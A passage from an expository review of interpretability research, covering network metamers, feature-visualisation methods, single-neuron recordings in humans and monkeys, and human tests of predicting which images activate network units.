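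To measure recognition, Feather and colleagues briefly showed people an image, followed by a noise pattern, and had them choose one of 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. Twenty-two participants judged metamers from five standard image classifiers, and 21 judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers less often when they were generated from later stages. At the last stages, recognition was close to chance, although the networks still classified the metamers as well as the natural images.

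A confusion matrix with 16 true categories and 16 responses shows which mistakes people make as well as how often they are correct. If people had consistently mistaken metamers of dogs for bears, for example, that would suggest that the images preserved some animal features. For metamers from late stages, Feather and colleagues found no reliable structure in the responses. As far as this test could detect, viewers saw nothing that distinguished the categories.

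Changing how the networks learn did not remove the effect. Networks trained without category labels also produced unrecognisable late-stage metamers, as did networks trained on restyled pictures that make texture a less reliable cue. People's recognition declined in the same way for metamers from two speech-recognition networks, where they had to identify a word from 793 options.

People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often than metamers from standard networks. In adversarial training, researchers repeatedly make small changes to the training images that are designed to mislead the network, then train it to give the right label anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not bring the same improvement. However, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images, and when people choose among only 16 categories, they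 can pick the right one even for a badly distorted picture.

It is unclear which part of adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Resistance to misleading changes may not be the cause, because its correlation with recognisability among 25 adversarially trained networks was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but one had much more recognisable metamers, especially at intermediate stages. That version blurs its internal images before shrinking them, which makes fine detail less likely to reappear as false coarse patterns.

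Feather and colleagues also added a penalty for rough images, similar to the penalties used in activation maximisation. The penalty made metamers from a standard network easier to recognise, but not as much as adversarial training did. They left such penalties out of their main experiments because a penalty can make an image look natural without changing what the network treats as equivalent.

### Do other networks recognise metamers?

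Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the others and found that the other networks mostly failed to recognise them. This suggests that people's failure to recognise metamers does not come from a difference between human vision and artificial networks in general. Late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to other networks, but metamers from adversarially trained networks were recognised more often. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

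This suggests that much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is peculiar to one network. People might have similar peculiarities, in which case an image that is meaningless to one person could produce the same internal responses in someone else as a photograph does. Nobody can currently test this in the same way, because making metamers requires access to all the internal responses. *MAME* describes an alternative that uses feedback from human viewers to explore metamers. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

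Several networks can share a response that people lack. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified in the same way with high confidence. When the alternative labels had similar features, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. Two networks agreed on a label over 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The researchers had selected these images for agreement between networks, so the images are unusual cases and do not contradict the overall correlation for metamers.

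### What newer synthesis methods changed

Görgün and colleagues wanted images that people could understand more easily, including for larger and more recent networks. Their method, VITAL, adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of real images, rather than maximising a unit's activation. The real images are random examples of a class for an output unit, or the image crops that activate a hidden unit most. The method discourages an image with the same eye repeated 50 times, because it would have too many high activations in some channels.

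For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. Without this step, the image for a unit that responds to ears might contain grass, for example, because many pictures of animals do.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to assess the images in three tasks. In the first two, people rated from 1 to 5 how well an image for an output unit fitted its class name and how well an image for a hidden unit fitted the crops that activate that unit most. The researchers report about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 for VITAL as for the methods they compared it with. In the third task, people described an image for an output unit in their own words, and a language model scored how close each description was to the true class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods.

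The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, since viewers had no label or reference picture. But they cover only output units, for which Gale and colleagues had already obtained recognisable images in most cases. The study has no such descriptions for hidden units, so it is unclear whether VITAL would raise the 4.3% that Gale and colleagues found in conv5. The high ratings for hidden units are also partly due to the method, because VITAL makes an image resemble the crops that activate a unit most, and viewers rated its resemblance to crops of the same kind.

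A second study, with 42 people, used multiple-choice questions about ResNet-50 units:

| Method | Output units, correct | Hidden units, correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not available |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

MACO and Fourier are activation maximisation methods, while DeepInversion makes images only for output classes. The percentages for hidden units are consistent with 126 answers per method. If that count is right, VITAL led MACO by eight answers, on only nine units. VITAL is a modest improvement over methods that already scored well.

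Multiple-choice questions can also be easier than naming what a unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images fits the unit. People can easily tell from the weakly activating images that the unit does not detect corn, which is enough to choose correctly, but it is still hard to say what the unit does detect. A score of 95% may therefore overstate how well people understand the images.

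Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that participants had low confidence in some of the images for hidden units and that complex scenes remained hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that, for one large vision transformer, the images for classes such as scorpion and water snake did not clearly show the animal.

Unlike the unrecognisable images, VITAL's images show what a unit's strongest natural inputs have in common. This helps people name the unit, but VITAL does not search for everything that could make it fire. A unit with a clear VITAL image of a dog could still respond more strongly to static. *DEXTER* (2025) does maximise activation, but by adjusting a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion. This keeps the search close to pictures the generator can draw from a description, so it is unlikely to find the static even if the static activates the unit more.

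## Neurons recorded in brains

Neuroscientists also name neurons after the pictures that make them respond most. A biological neuron's activation is its firing rate, the number of brief electrical pulses, or spikes, it produces in a given time. Researchers have to measure it with an electrode beside the neuron, in sessions with a patient that last only about half an hour, so they can test far fewer pictures than they can with a network. But they can compare the neuron's firing with what the patient reports seeing, which is impossible with a network.

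### ROC curves for single neurons

Physiologists have long used an ideal observer, a procedure that decodes a stimulus from neural activity as well as possible, to judge neurons. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* lists more than a dozen earlier examples. In two of the best-known, Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, and Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, compared how well monkeys and single neurons from their visual cortex could judge which way a noisy display was moving. An ROC curve compares a neuron's spike counts for the two directions, and the area under it is the share of correct answers an observer would give by relying on that neuron alone. On average, this share was close to the monkey's own score.

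The group's follow-up, *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996), found that when the display stays the same, a neuron's firing varies with the monkey's choice, but only weakly. A neuron can therefore distinguish stimuli well even though its firing predicts little about what the animal will report on a particular trial.

### One person in many pictures

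Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used ROC curves to test whether a neuron responds selectively to one person across very different pictures. Their eight patients had epilepsy, and doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began.

The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures to find some that made a neuron respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had produced a response. They made 993 recordings, each from a single neuron or from a few neighbouring neurons that the electrode could not separate. "Neuron" covers both here. Of the 993 neurons, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the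 pictures shown.

The ROC test for a neuron and a person worked as follows:

1. For each picture, take the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after it appears.
2. Draw the neuron's ROC curve, treating the person's pictures as those with the concept and all other pictures as those without it.
3. Do the same for 99 randomly chosen sets with the same number of pictures.
4. Count the neuron as invariant if its area is larger than all 99.

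Of the 132 neurons, 51 passed, compared with the one or two that would pass by chance. Their areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. The best-known neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, so its area was 1.00. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no obvious visual features in common.

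These scores depend on what counts as the concept. The other 80 pictures included some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which did not activate the neuron even though she is just as recognisable in them. If the researchers had counted those pictures as Aniston, the area would have been lower. In another case, a patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and one neuron fired for both buildings. The researchers treated them as one landmark, so firing for the temple counted as correct. It would have counted as a false positive if they had labelled the photographs by the building shown.

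Eighty pictures are also too few to rule out false positives. A neuron that fires on 3.7% of pictures without Aniston would still have a 5% chance of firing on none of 80 such pictures chosen at random. Aniston is in far fewer than 3.7% of the things a person sees, so outside the laboratory such a neuron would fire mostly for other things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only a tiny part of the possible stimuli. They add that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each neuron may represent several things, and 8 of the 51 neurons responded to two.

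### Images evolved for face neurons

A much wider search for false positives comes from Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. They studied neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where some neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. They measured this preference with a face selectivity index:

FSI = (response to faces − response to other objects) / (response to faces + response to other objects)

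Each response is an average firing rate minus the neuron's background rate. An FSI of 0.5 means a threefold difference, as with CCMAS, which has the same form. The index can exceed 1 if other objects reduce firing below the background rate. Bardon and colleagues defined face neurons as those with an FSI above 0.5 in the central part of this region. They left out a part further back, where neurons often have a high FSI but respond to single eyes. They defined non-face neurons as those with an FSI below 0.

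The researchers then used a method called XDream to evolve images for each neuron. It is a form of activation maximisation that needs no gradient:

1. An image generator produces a batch of images, which at first look like noise.
2. The monkey views them while an electrode records the neuron's firing.
3. A genetic algorithm selects the images that produced the most firing and varies them.
4. The generator draws the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

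This is a closed loop because the neuron's responses determine what the monkey sees next. The main analysis covers 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 for non-face neurons. Overall, the evolved images activated face neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images.

To find out whether people saw faces in these images, Bardon and colleagues gave online participants six tasks:

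1. Describe the image in one word.
2. Choose the best of five categories.
3. Choose which of two photographs looks more like it.
4. Click on the mouth, guessing if necessary.
5. Say whether there is a face in the image.
6. Rate its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

The generator cannot produce realistic photographs, which might by itself make faces hard to recognise. As a control, the researchers had the same generator redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could. Here are the average results for four of the tasks:

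| Measure | Face photographs | Redrawn faces | Evolved, face neurons | Evolved, non-face neurons | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, there is a face" | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Faceness, 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Spread of clicks for the mouth | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Similarity to descriptions of face photographs | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

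Entropy measures the spread of clicks, and is zero if everyone clicks in the same place. The last row compares people's words with one another using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The researchers could not simply compare the words with "face", because people usually described a face as a "woman" or "girl", and WordNet puts "woman" closer to "butterfly" than to "face".

The redrawn faces are the most informative comparison. In the yes/no task, the generator's style accounts for only 10 points of the 75-point drop from face photographs to images evolved for face neurons. In the rating task, it accounts for more than half of the drop (1.8 of 3.3 points). The style therefore affects how face-like a picture looks much more than whether people see a face at all.

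We can also allow for people's general readiness to see faces in this style by using the images evolved for non-face neurons as a baseline. The sensitivity measure d′ is then z(0.84) − z(0.11), or about 2.2, for redrawn faces and z(0.19) − z(0.11), or about 0.35, for images evolved for face neurons. These images contain slightly more of a face than the baseline images, but far less than the generator can draw.

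### The five-way choices as a confusion matrix

In the second task, the five options came from a list of ten: book, butterfly, car, chair, cloud, dog, face, fruit, tree and wheel. The answers form a confusion matrix, with the type of picture in the rows and the chosen label in the columns. Since the options changed from trial to trial, each cell gives the share of trials on which people chose that label when it was available, and chance is 20%.

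| Picture | "Face" | "Dog" | Average of the other eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved for face neurons | 44% | 36% | 15% |
| Evolved for non-face neurons | 27% | 31% | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Half the labels were available on each trial, so the ten cells in a row must add up to about 200%.

People labelled photographs correctly 97% to 99% of the time, including 97% for faces. The evolved images have no correct label, but people's answers still show what they saw in them. Feather and colleagues had found no reliable structure in a matrix of people's answers for late-stage metamers. For the evolved images, people clearly favoured two labels, and they chose "face" significantly more often for images evolved for face neurons than for the other evolved images.

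"Dog" may have been partly a substitute for "monkey", which was not on the list. When people could use any word, they most often described images evolved for face neurons as "monkey" (14%, against 3% for the other evolved images). In the third task, which used no labels, people preferred photographs of dogs 70% and photographs of faces 68% of the time. So people saw something in many of these images, and it often resembled an animal.

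How often people reported seeing a face depended on how they were asked. For the same 39 images, people used "face" in 4% of one-word descriptions, answered "yes" 19% of the time when asked whether they saw a face, and chose "face" from five options 44% of the time.

### Ordinary pictures hid the difference

Bardon and colleagues also collected faceness ratings for 131 ordinary pictures they had shown to the monkeys, including faces, animals, objects and face-like things such as a jack-o'-lantern. Face neurons tended to fire more for pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with −0.07 for non-face neurons. Among pictures of non-face objects alone, the firing of neurons with a higher FSI still tended to follow the ratings more closely, so the contrast between faces and everything else did not fully explain the pattern.

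The evolved images produced some of the highest firing rates, even though their ratings were close to those of non-face objects. The other pictures alone would have supported the conclusion that face neurons respond to how much a picture looks like a face. Bardon and colleagues instead conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces but can occur without one.

However, the results do not give a false positive rate for ordinary vision, because the researchers looked for images that produced strong firing, and a monkey is unlikely to see similar images outside the experiment. A neuron could fire for every evolved image and still detect faces well among the things a monkey normally sees. Bardon and colleagues accept that face neurons may well serve to detect faces, and say that testing this would require interfering with the neurons.

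The neurons also belonged to monkeys, while the viewers were people. Monkeys might see the evolved images as more or less face-like than people do, and human face neurons might not respond to them. People gave photographs of monkey faces a rating of at least 3, so the evolved images were not simply monkey faces that people failed to recognise as faces. But a monkey might still recognise a distorted monkey face more easily than a person.

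A group of neurons may represent faces more accurately than any of its members. If each face neuron responds to different features, an image evolved for one might have little effect on most of the others, and the group as a whole would not signal a face. Bardon and colleagues did not test this. They did check that their results held under looser definitions of a face neuron, which raised the number of evolved images from 86 to as many as 315.

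### Pictures at the edge of visibility

The opposite approach keeps the picture the same and varies whether the person recognises it. *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition* (Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues, 2008) did this with five epilepsy patients. Most sessions used 16 pictures of familiar people, animals, landmarks or objects, chosen because they had produced the largest responses in an earlier session. Each picture appeared for 33, 66, 132 or 264 milliseconds, eight times at each duration. A scrambled image then replaced it, to stop any trace lingering in the eye. After each presentation, the patient pressed a key to say whether they had recognised what was in the picture.

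Patients recognised 47% of the pictures shown for 33 milliseconds and 96% of those shown for 264. Of 440 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, 68 responded to at least one picture, giving 98 neuron-picture pairs. The firing of some of these neurons closely matched the patient's reports of recognition. One neuron responded to a picture of the World Trade Center. When the picture appeared for 66 milliseconds, the patient recognised it on three of eight trials. The neuron fired five to eight spikes on each of those three trials and none on the other five.

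Longer presentations make recognition more likely, so they might also explain the stronger firing. To rule this out, the researchers examined 29 cases in which a patient saw the same picture for the same duration, recognising it on four trials and failing to on four others. Firing was significantly higher on the recognised trials. Across all recognised trials, firing did not differ significantly between presentations of 33, 66 and 132 milliseconds, but it was higher at 264 milliseconds.

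They also drew ROC curves, this time to measure how well the number of spikes on each trial separated recognised trials from unrecognised ones. For the 55 pairs with at least five unrecognised trials, the median area under the curve was 0.71, compared with 0.52 for spikes recorded before the picture appeared.

An area of 0.71 is clearly better than chance but much lower than the World Trade Center example suggests. This value also seems to combine the four durations, while the comparison of the 29 cases does not. Quian Quiroga and colleagues call the responses "all-or-none", which fits their best examples better than their median.

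The patients' reports have limits too. Every trial showed a familiar picture, so nobody knows how often patients would have claimed to recognise one when none was there. They also did not have to say what they had seen, and may sometimes have recognised the wrong person.

Later work suggests that these neurons may still fire when a person doesn't recognize the stimulus. *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2017) reports recordings from 2,735 neurons. In a commentary, Fu and Rutishauser describe the responses to stimuli that failed to reach awareness as weaker and delayed. With a low enough threshold, such a neuron would count as firing while the person reported seeing nothing.

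The link between firing and recognition also does not show that the neurons produce recognition. They start to fire about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, which is too late for them to be part of the recognition process, according to the 2008 study. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, argues that the neurons more likely reflect a person's awareness of a concept in order to remember it later.

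### Why the two results are compatible

The monkey neurons fire strongly in response to images in which people see no face, while the human neurons mostly stop firing when people fail to recognise a picture. Anatomy partly explains this difference. The monkey neurons are in a region that analyses what the eyes take in, while the human neurons are in a later region that receives the results of that analysis and helps to store memories.

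The two experiments also measure different errors. Bardon and colleagues start with images that make a neuron fire and ask whether people see the concept in them, which can reveal firing without recognition. Their experiment cannot show whether the neurons would stop firing for a face that went unnoticed, because the faces in their photographs were easy to see. In the 2008 study, each ROC curve uses only a picture already known to activate the neuron. The curve can therefore show that firing falls when recognition fails, but not whether an unrelated image would activate the neuron just as well.

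The same neuron could therefore pass one test and fail the other. The World Trade Center neuron might track the patient's recognition of that picture perfectly and also respond strongly to some abstract pattern the patient has never seen. To find out, researchers would have to evolve images for neurons in the human medial temporal lobe and ask the patient what they see in each one.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

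If "face" is the wrong name for a neuron, a longer description of visual features might work better. Lad, Franke and colleagues tried this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026) for neurons in two earlier visual areas of monkeys, V1 and V4. They used digital twins, networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image, so they could test 1.2 million photographs per neuron.

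For each neuron, a language model wrote detailed captions for the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and summarised what they had in common. The researchers told it to use concrete visual terms, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight, rather than categories such as "an eye". For neurons normally active enough for a drop in firing to be informative, the model also described the 15 photographs with the lowest responses. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions, and the researchers searched for the position, size and rotation that gave the most extreme response from the digital twin.

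The table gives the share of neurons whose response to the best of these pictures was more extreme than a given percentile of their responses to photographs. The last column gives the share for random photographs after the same adjustments to position, size and rotation.

| Area and type of response | Threshold | From description | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, strong | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
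| V4, strong | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, weak | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, strong | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, strong | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, weak | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the test is easier than these percentages suggest. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are above the 95th percentile, so a picture can pass while producing a much weaker response than the 15 photographs the description was based on. Only the best picture has to pass, and the random comparison does not seem to have the same advantage. The best of ten random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile for about 40% of neurons, but the 99th for only about 10%, so the results at the 99th percentile are harder to explain by selection.

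Like the check used in Concept Induction, the test cannot reject a description for being too narrow. Lad and colleagues report one such mismatch. A V4 neuron responds to eye-like shapes whatever the background colour, but the generated pictures did not fully reflect this.

All these responses are predictions, because the researchers did not show the new pictures to the monkeys. They kept only neurons that the digital twins predicted well, which excluded 48% of those recorded in V4. The language model, image generator and V4 twin may also share biases, because all three learned from images similar to those in ImageNet. Lad and colleagues call direct experiments an essential next step. Their procedure also had no human viewers, so it does not show whether a person given one of these descriptions could tell which pictures would make the neuron fire.

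## Can people predict which input a unit prefers?

Several groups have tested whether people can tell which pictures will activate a unit in an artificial network. Participants study example images and then choose between two new ones. They don't have to name anything, which matters because people may learn what a unit responds to even if they have no word for it. In the study by Gale and colleagues, viewers reported a common object in only about a fifth of cases for hidden units, but they might still have been able to pick out photographs that activate those units.

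Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, developed the task for hidden units. In its main version, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating images, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on average.

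### Why the share of correct choices is an area under a curve

Suppose the participant judges how well each new photograph fits the strongly activating images, picks the one that seems to fit better, and guesses when they tie. The share of correct choices is then the chance that the strongly activating photograph seems to fit better, plus half the chance of a tie. This is the AUC, calculated from a person's impressions instead of a unit's activations. The usual roles are reversed, since the unit's activation determines the correct answer and the person is the detector.

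The two quantities are equal only if researchers draw the two photographs independently and the participant judges each one as they would if they saw it alone. The participant must also not favour one position, since that would lower the score even if they understood the unit well. A network's score is the average of many such areas, so 90% could mean 100% for eight units and 50% for two.

The score also reflects only the images in the test. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and took the strongly activating ones from ranks 91 to 110 and the weakly activating ones from the bottom 20. A high score shows that people can separate these two extremes, but the test includes none of the 49,870 photographs in between.

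### Natural and synthetic reference images

Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments on channels in GoogLeNet. The first had 10 participants, all familiar with such networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and covered 80.

| Reference images shown | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
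| Second experiment, one strong | 73% | 64% |

Participants in the first experiment performed close to chance without reference images, so they could not reliably tell the answer from the photographs alone. Synthetic reference images clearly helped, but natural ones helped more. Experts did no better than other participants.

The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the natural ones, so a stronger response did not make an image more informative. When the researchers stopped the optimisation at natural levels of activation, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

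Natural reference images may have an advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair if we want to predict responses to photographs, but the test cannot show whether people would recognise the unnatural inputs that also activate a unit.

### Covering part of a photograph

Photographs have another possible weakness. A dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so strongly activating photographs may not show which of them the unit responds to. Supporters of synthetic images expected them to isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

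They took a photograph that activated a GoogLeNet unit strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation as much as possible and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Fifty people took part in each condition:

| Reference images or rule | Correct |
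|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Natural, blurred or mixed images | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the more uniform area | 63% |

Synthetic images therefore gave people no detectable advantage over natural ones. Both kinds of image helped a little, but people who had studied them did only about four points better than simple rules that use no information about the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so misunderstanding the task cannot explain the low scores.

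These percentages cannot be compared with the earlier 92%, because both pictures are copies of the same photograph rather than independent draws, and the difference in activation between them was sometimes small. Accuracy tended to rise with that difference. As Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed-size patch also cannot always cover the relevant feature precisely.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 174 participants, using newer synthetic images made with MACO. Both the visualisation condition and the network affected how often people chose correctly. The experiment tested only output units, so it does not overturn the 2021 result for hidden units.

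### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the original two-choice task to 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. Thirty people judged each unit.

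With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet. People did better with natural images than with synthetic ones in every network where the researchers tested both. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's synthetic images more helpful, much as it had made metamers more recognisable, but they were still less helpful than natural ones.

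The researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically important. Their data are therefore better evidence against a large benefit from scale than against a small one.

Accuracy depended much more on which photographs people had to judge. For two networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but used less extreme test photographs. At the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not necessarily easy to predict with less extreme ones.

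The 99th percentile is a demanding test for a unit that responds to something rare. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the photographs. A perfect detector for one class would give its strongest responses to that 0.1%, so a photograph at the 99th percentile would not show the class. People could understand such a unit perfectly and still fail. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the test is fair because activations have a single peak and tail off smoothly. But a class that makes up one photograph in a thousand could easily be hidden in the tail, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people misunderstood the strongest responses.

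### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Human tests are expensive, and the 2023 comparison cost at least $12,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate each test photograph's average similarity to the strong reference images and to the weak ones.
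2. Subtract the second average from the first. Call the result d⁺ for the strongly activating photograph and d⁻ for the other.
3. Convert d⁺ − d⁻ into a probability of choosing correctly, using a scale fitted to 5% of the human results.
4. Average this probability over 20 trials for the unit.

The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit had about 30 human answers, so the per-unit results are noisy, and even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

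The researchers also used the method to predict new results. They selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, then tested 236 people on them. People were more accurate on the units predicted to be easy than on randomly chosen ones, and less accurate on those predicted to be hard. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, which averaged 0.99 for the easy units and about 0.6 for the hard ones.

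This method is a very good substitute for the human test, but its success also exposes a weakness in that test. The method uses only how alike the images look, with no description of what the unit does, and people may likewise be matching pictures by overall appearance. Participants in the 2020 study reported using cues such as colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. If a unit responds to yellow and black stripes, colour and texture are the right cues. But if someone has named the unit "bee", a perfect score would not support that name, because participants might succeed without noticing a bee.

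Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less predictable units. This result extends the 2023 finding that better networks are not easier to understand, but it uses the same task, so it has the same weaknesses.

### Choosing by elimination

Participants can also succeed by elimination, as the corn example showed. Someone who recognises the weakly activating photograph on half the trials and guesses on the rest will be right 75% of the time, even if they know nothing about what activates the unit. Some participants in the 2020 study reported using elimination.

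In a control experiment, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which show little or nothing about what it prefers. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The usual 50% baseline is therefore too low, by an amount that differs between networks.

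In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* subtracts each network's new baseline and concludes that ViT-B/32 is ahead, by about 26 points to 23. But that reversal depends on using subtraction. If we instead divide each network's margin over its baseline by the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, both get about 57%. The control experiment shows that small differences between networks are unreliable, but not which of these two is easier to understand.

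The weakly activating images may also reflect information that the network discards. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the next layer cannot distinguish a unit's most negative response from a slightly negative one. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that a later-layer unit's weakest and strongest images often have no visible relationship. People could learn to predict the weakest images from the strongest only in the first layer. Knowing that a later unit's weakest images show monkeys, for instance, may help someone choose correctly but reveal little about what the unit detects.

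### Single neurons and directions

The images that most strongly activate a polysemantic neuron may show several unrelated things, which makes it hard to predict what else will activate it. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested whether people find directions easier to predict, where a direction is a pattern of activation across many neurons in a layer. The study covered 80 neurons in ResNet-50 and collected 15,720 responses from 560 people.

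For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the whole layer's activations on them. They then used a method called CRAFT to approximate these activations as sums of a few patterns, with no negative amounts. They chose the pattern that was strongest in the largest number of these images. Participants then did the two-choice task with images that activated either the original neuron or the chosen pattern.

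People found the directions easier, especially in the deepest layers. In one experiment, the researchers also tried to stop participants from simply sorting the images by subject. They chose weak reference images with the same mix of ImageNet classes as the strong ones, or the same mix of broader categories if there were too few matches. This partly prevented shortcuts such as ruling out monkeys.

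The result supports the idea that a single neuron can combine several patterns that are easier to understand separately. However, each direction was derived only from the images that activated the neuron most strongly, and it captured the most common pattern among them. People could therefore predict a direction's preferred images well without understanding everything that activates the neuron. The study also found that removing directions affected the network's output more than removing neurons did, so the directions play a role in the network's computation as well as being a convenient way to sort pictures.

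### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants studied images that activated a sparse autoencoder feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and a language model measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered six vision transformers and about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

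| Network | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The two supervised networks learned from labelled images, while the other four are general-purpose models trained in other ways. All four scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on both pointing and agreement. Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict how understandable a network's features were. This supports the 2023 finding that better networks are not easier to understand, using a task without the main shortcut in the 2023 task.

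Six networks are too few to settle why they differ. The researchers also selected features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour networks trained with class labels. The heatmaps only estimate where a feature fires, although a second method of making them gave broadly the same ranking.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for both pointing and agreement.

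## Text: units and features in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its units has an activation for every token. Researchers can treat each token as a separate input, or treat a whole passage as one input and use the unit's highest activation in it. Either way, the confusion matrix works as it does for pictures.

Human recognition is harder to measure than unit activation. No text collection has labels for everything a unit might respond to, so researchers use a written description, such as "days of the week", and need a way to check whether each text fits it. Many recent studies use another language model for this.

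### One neuron, several patterns

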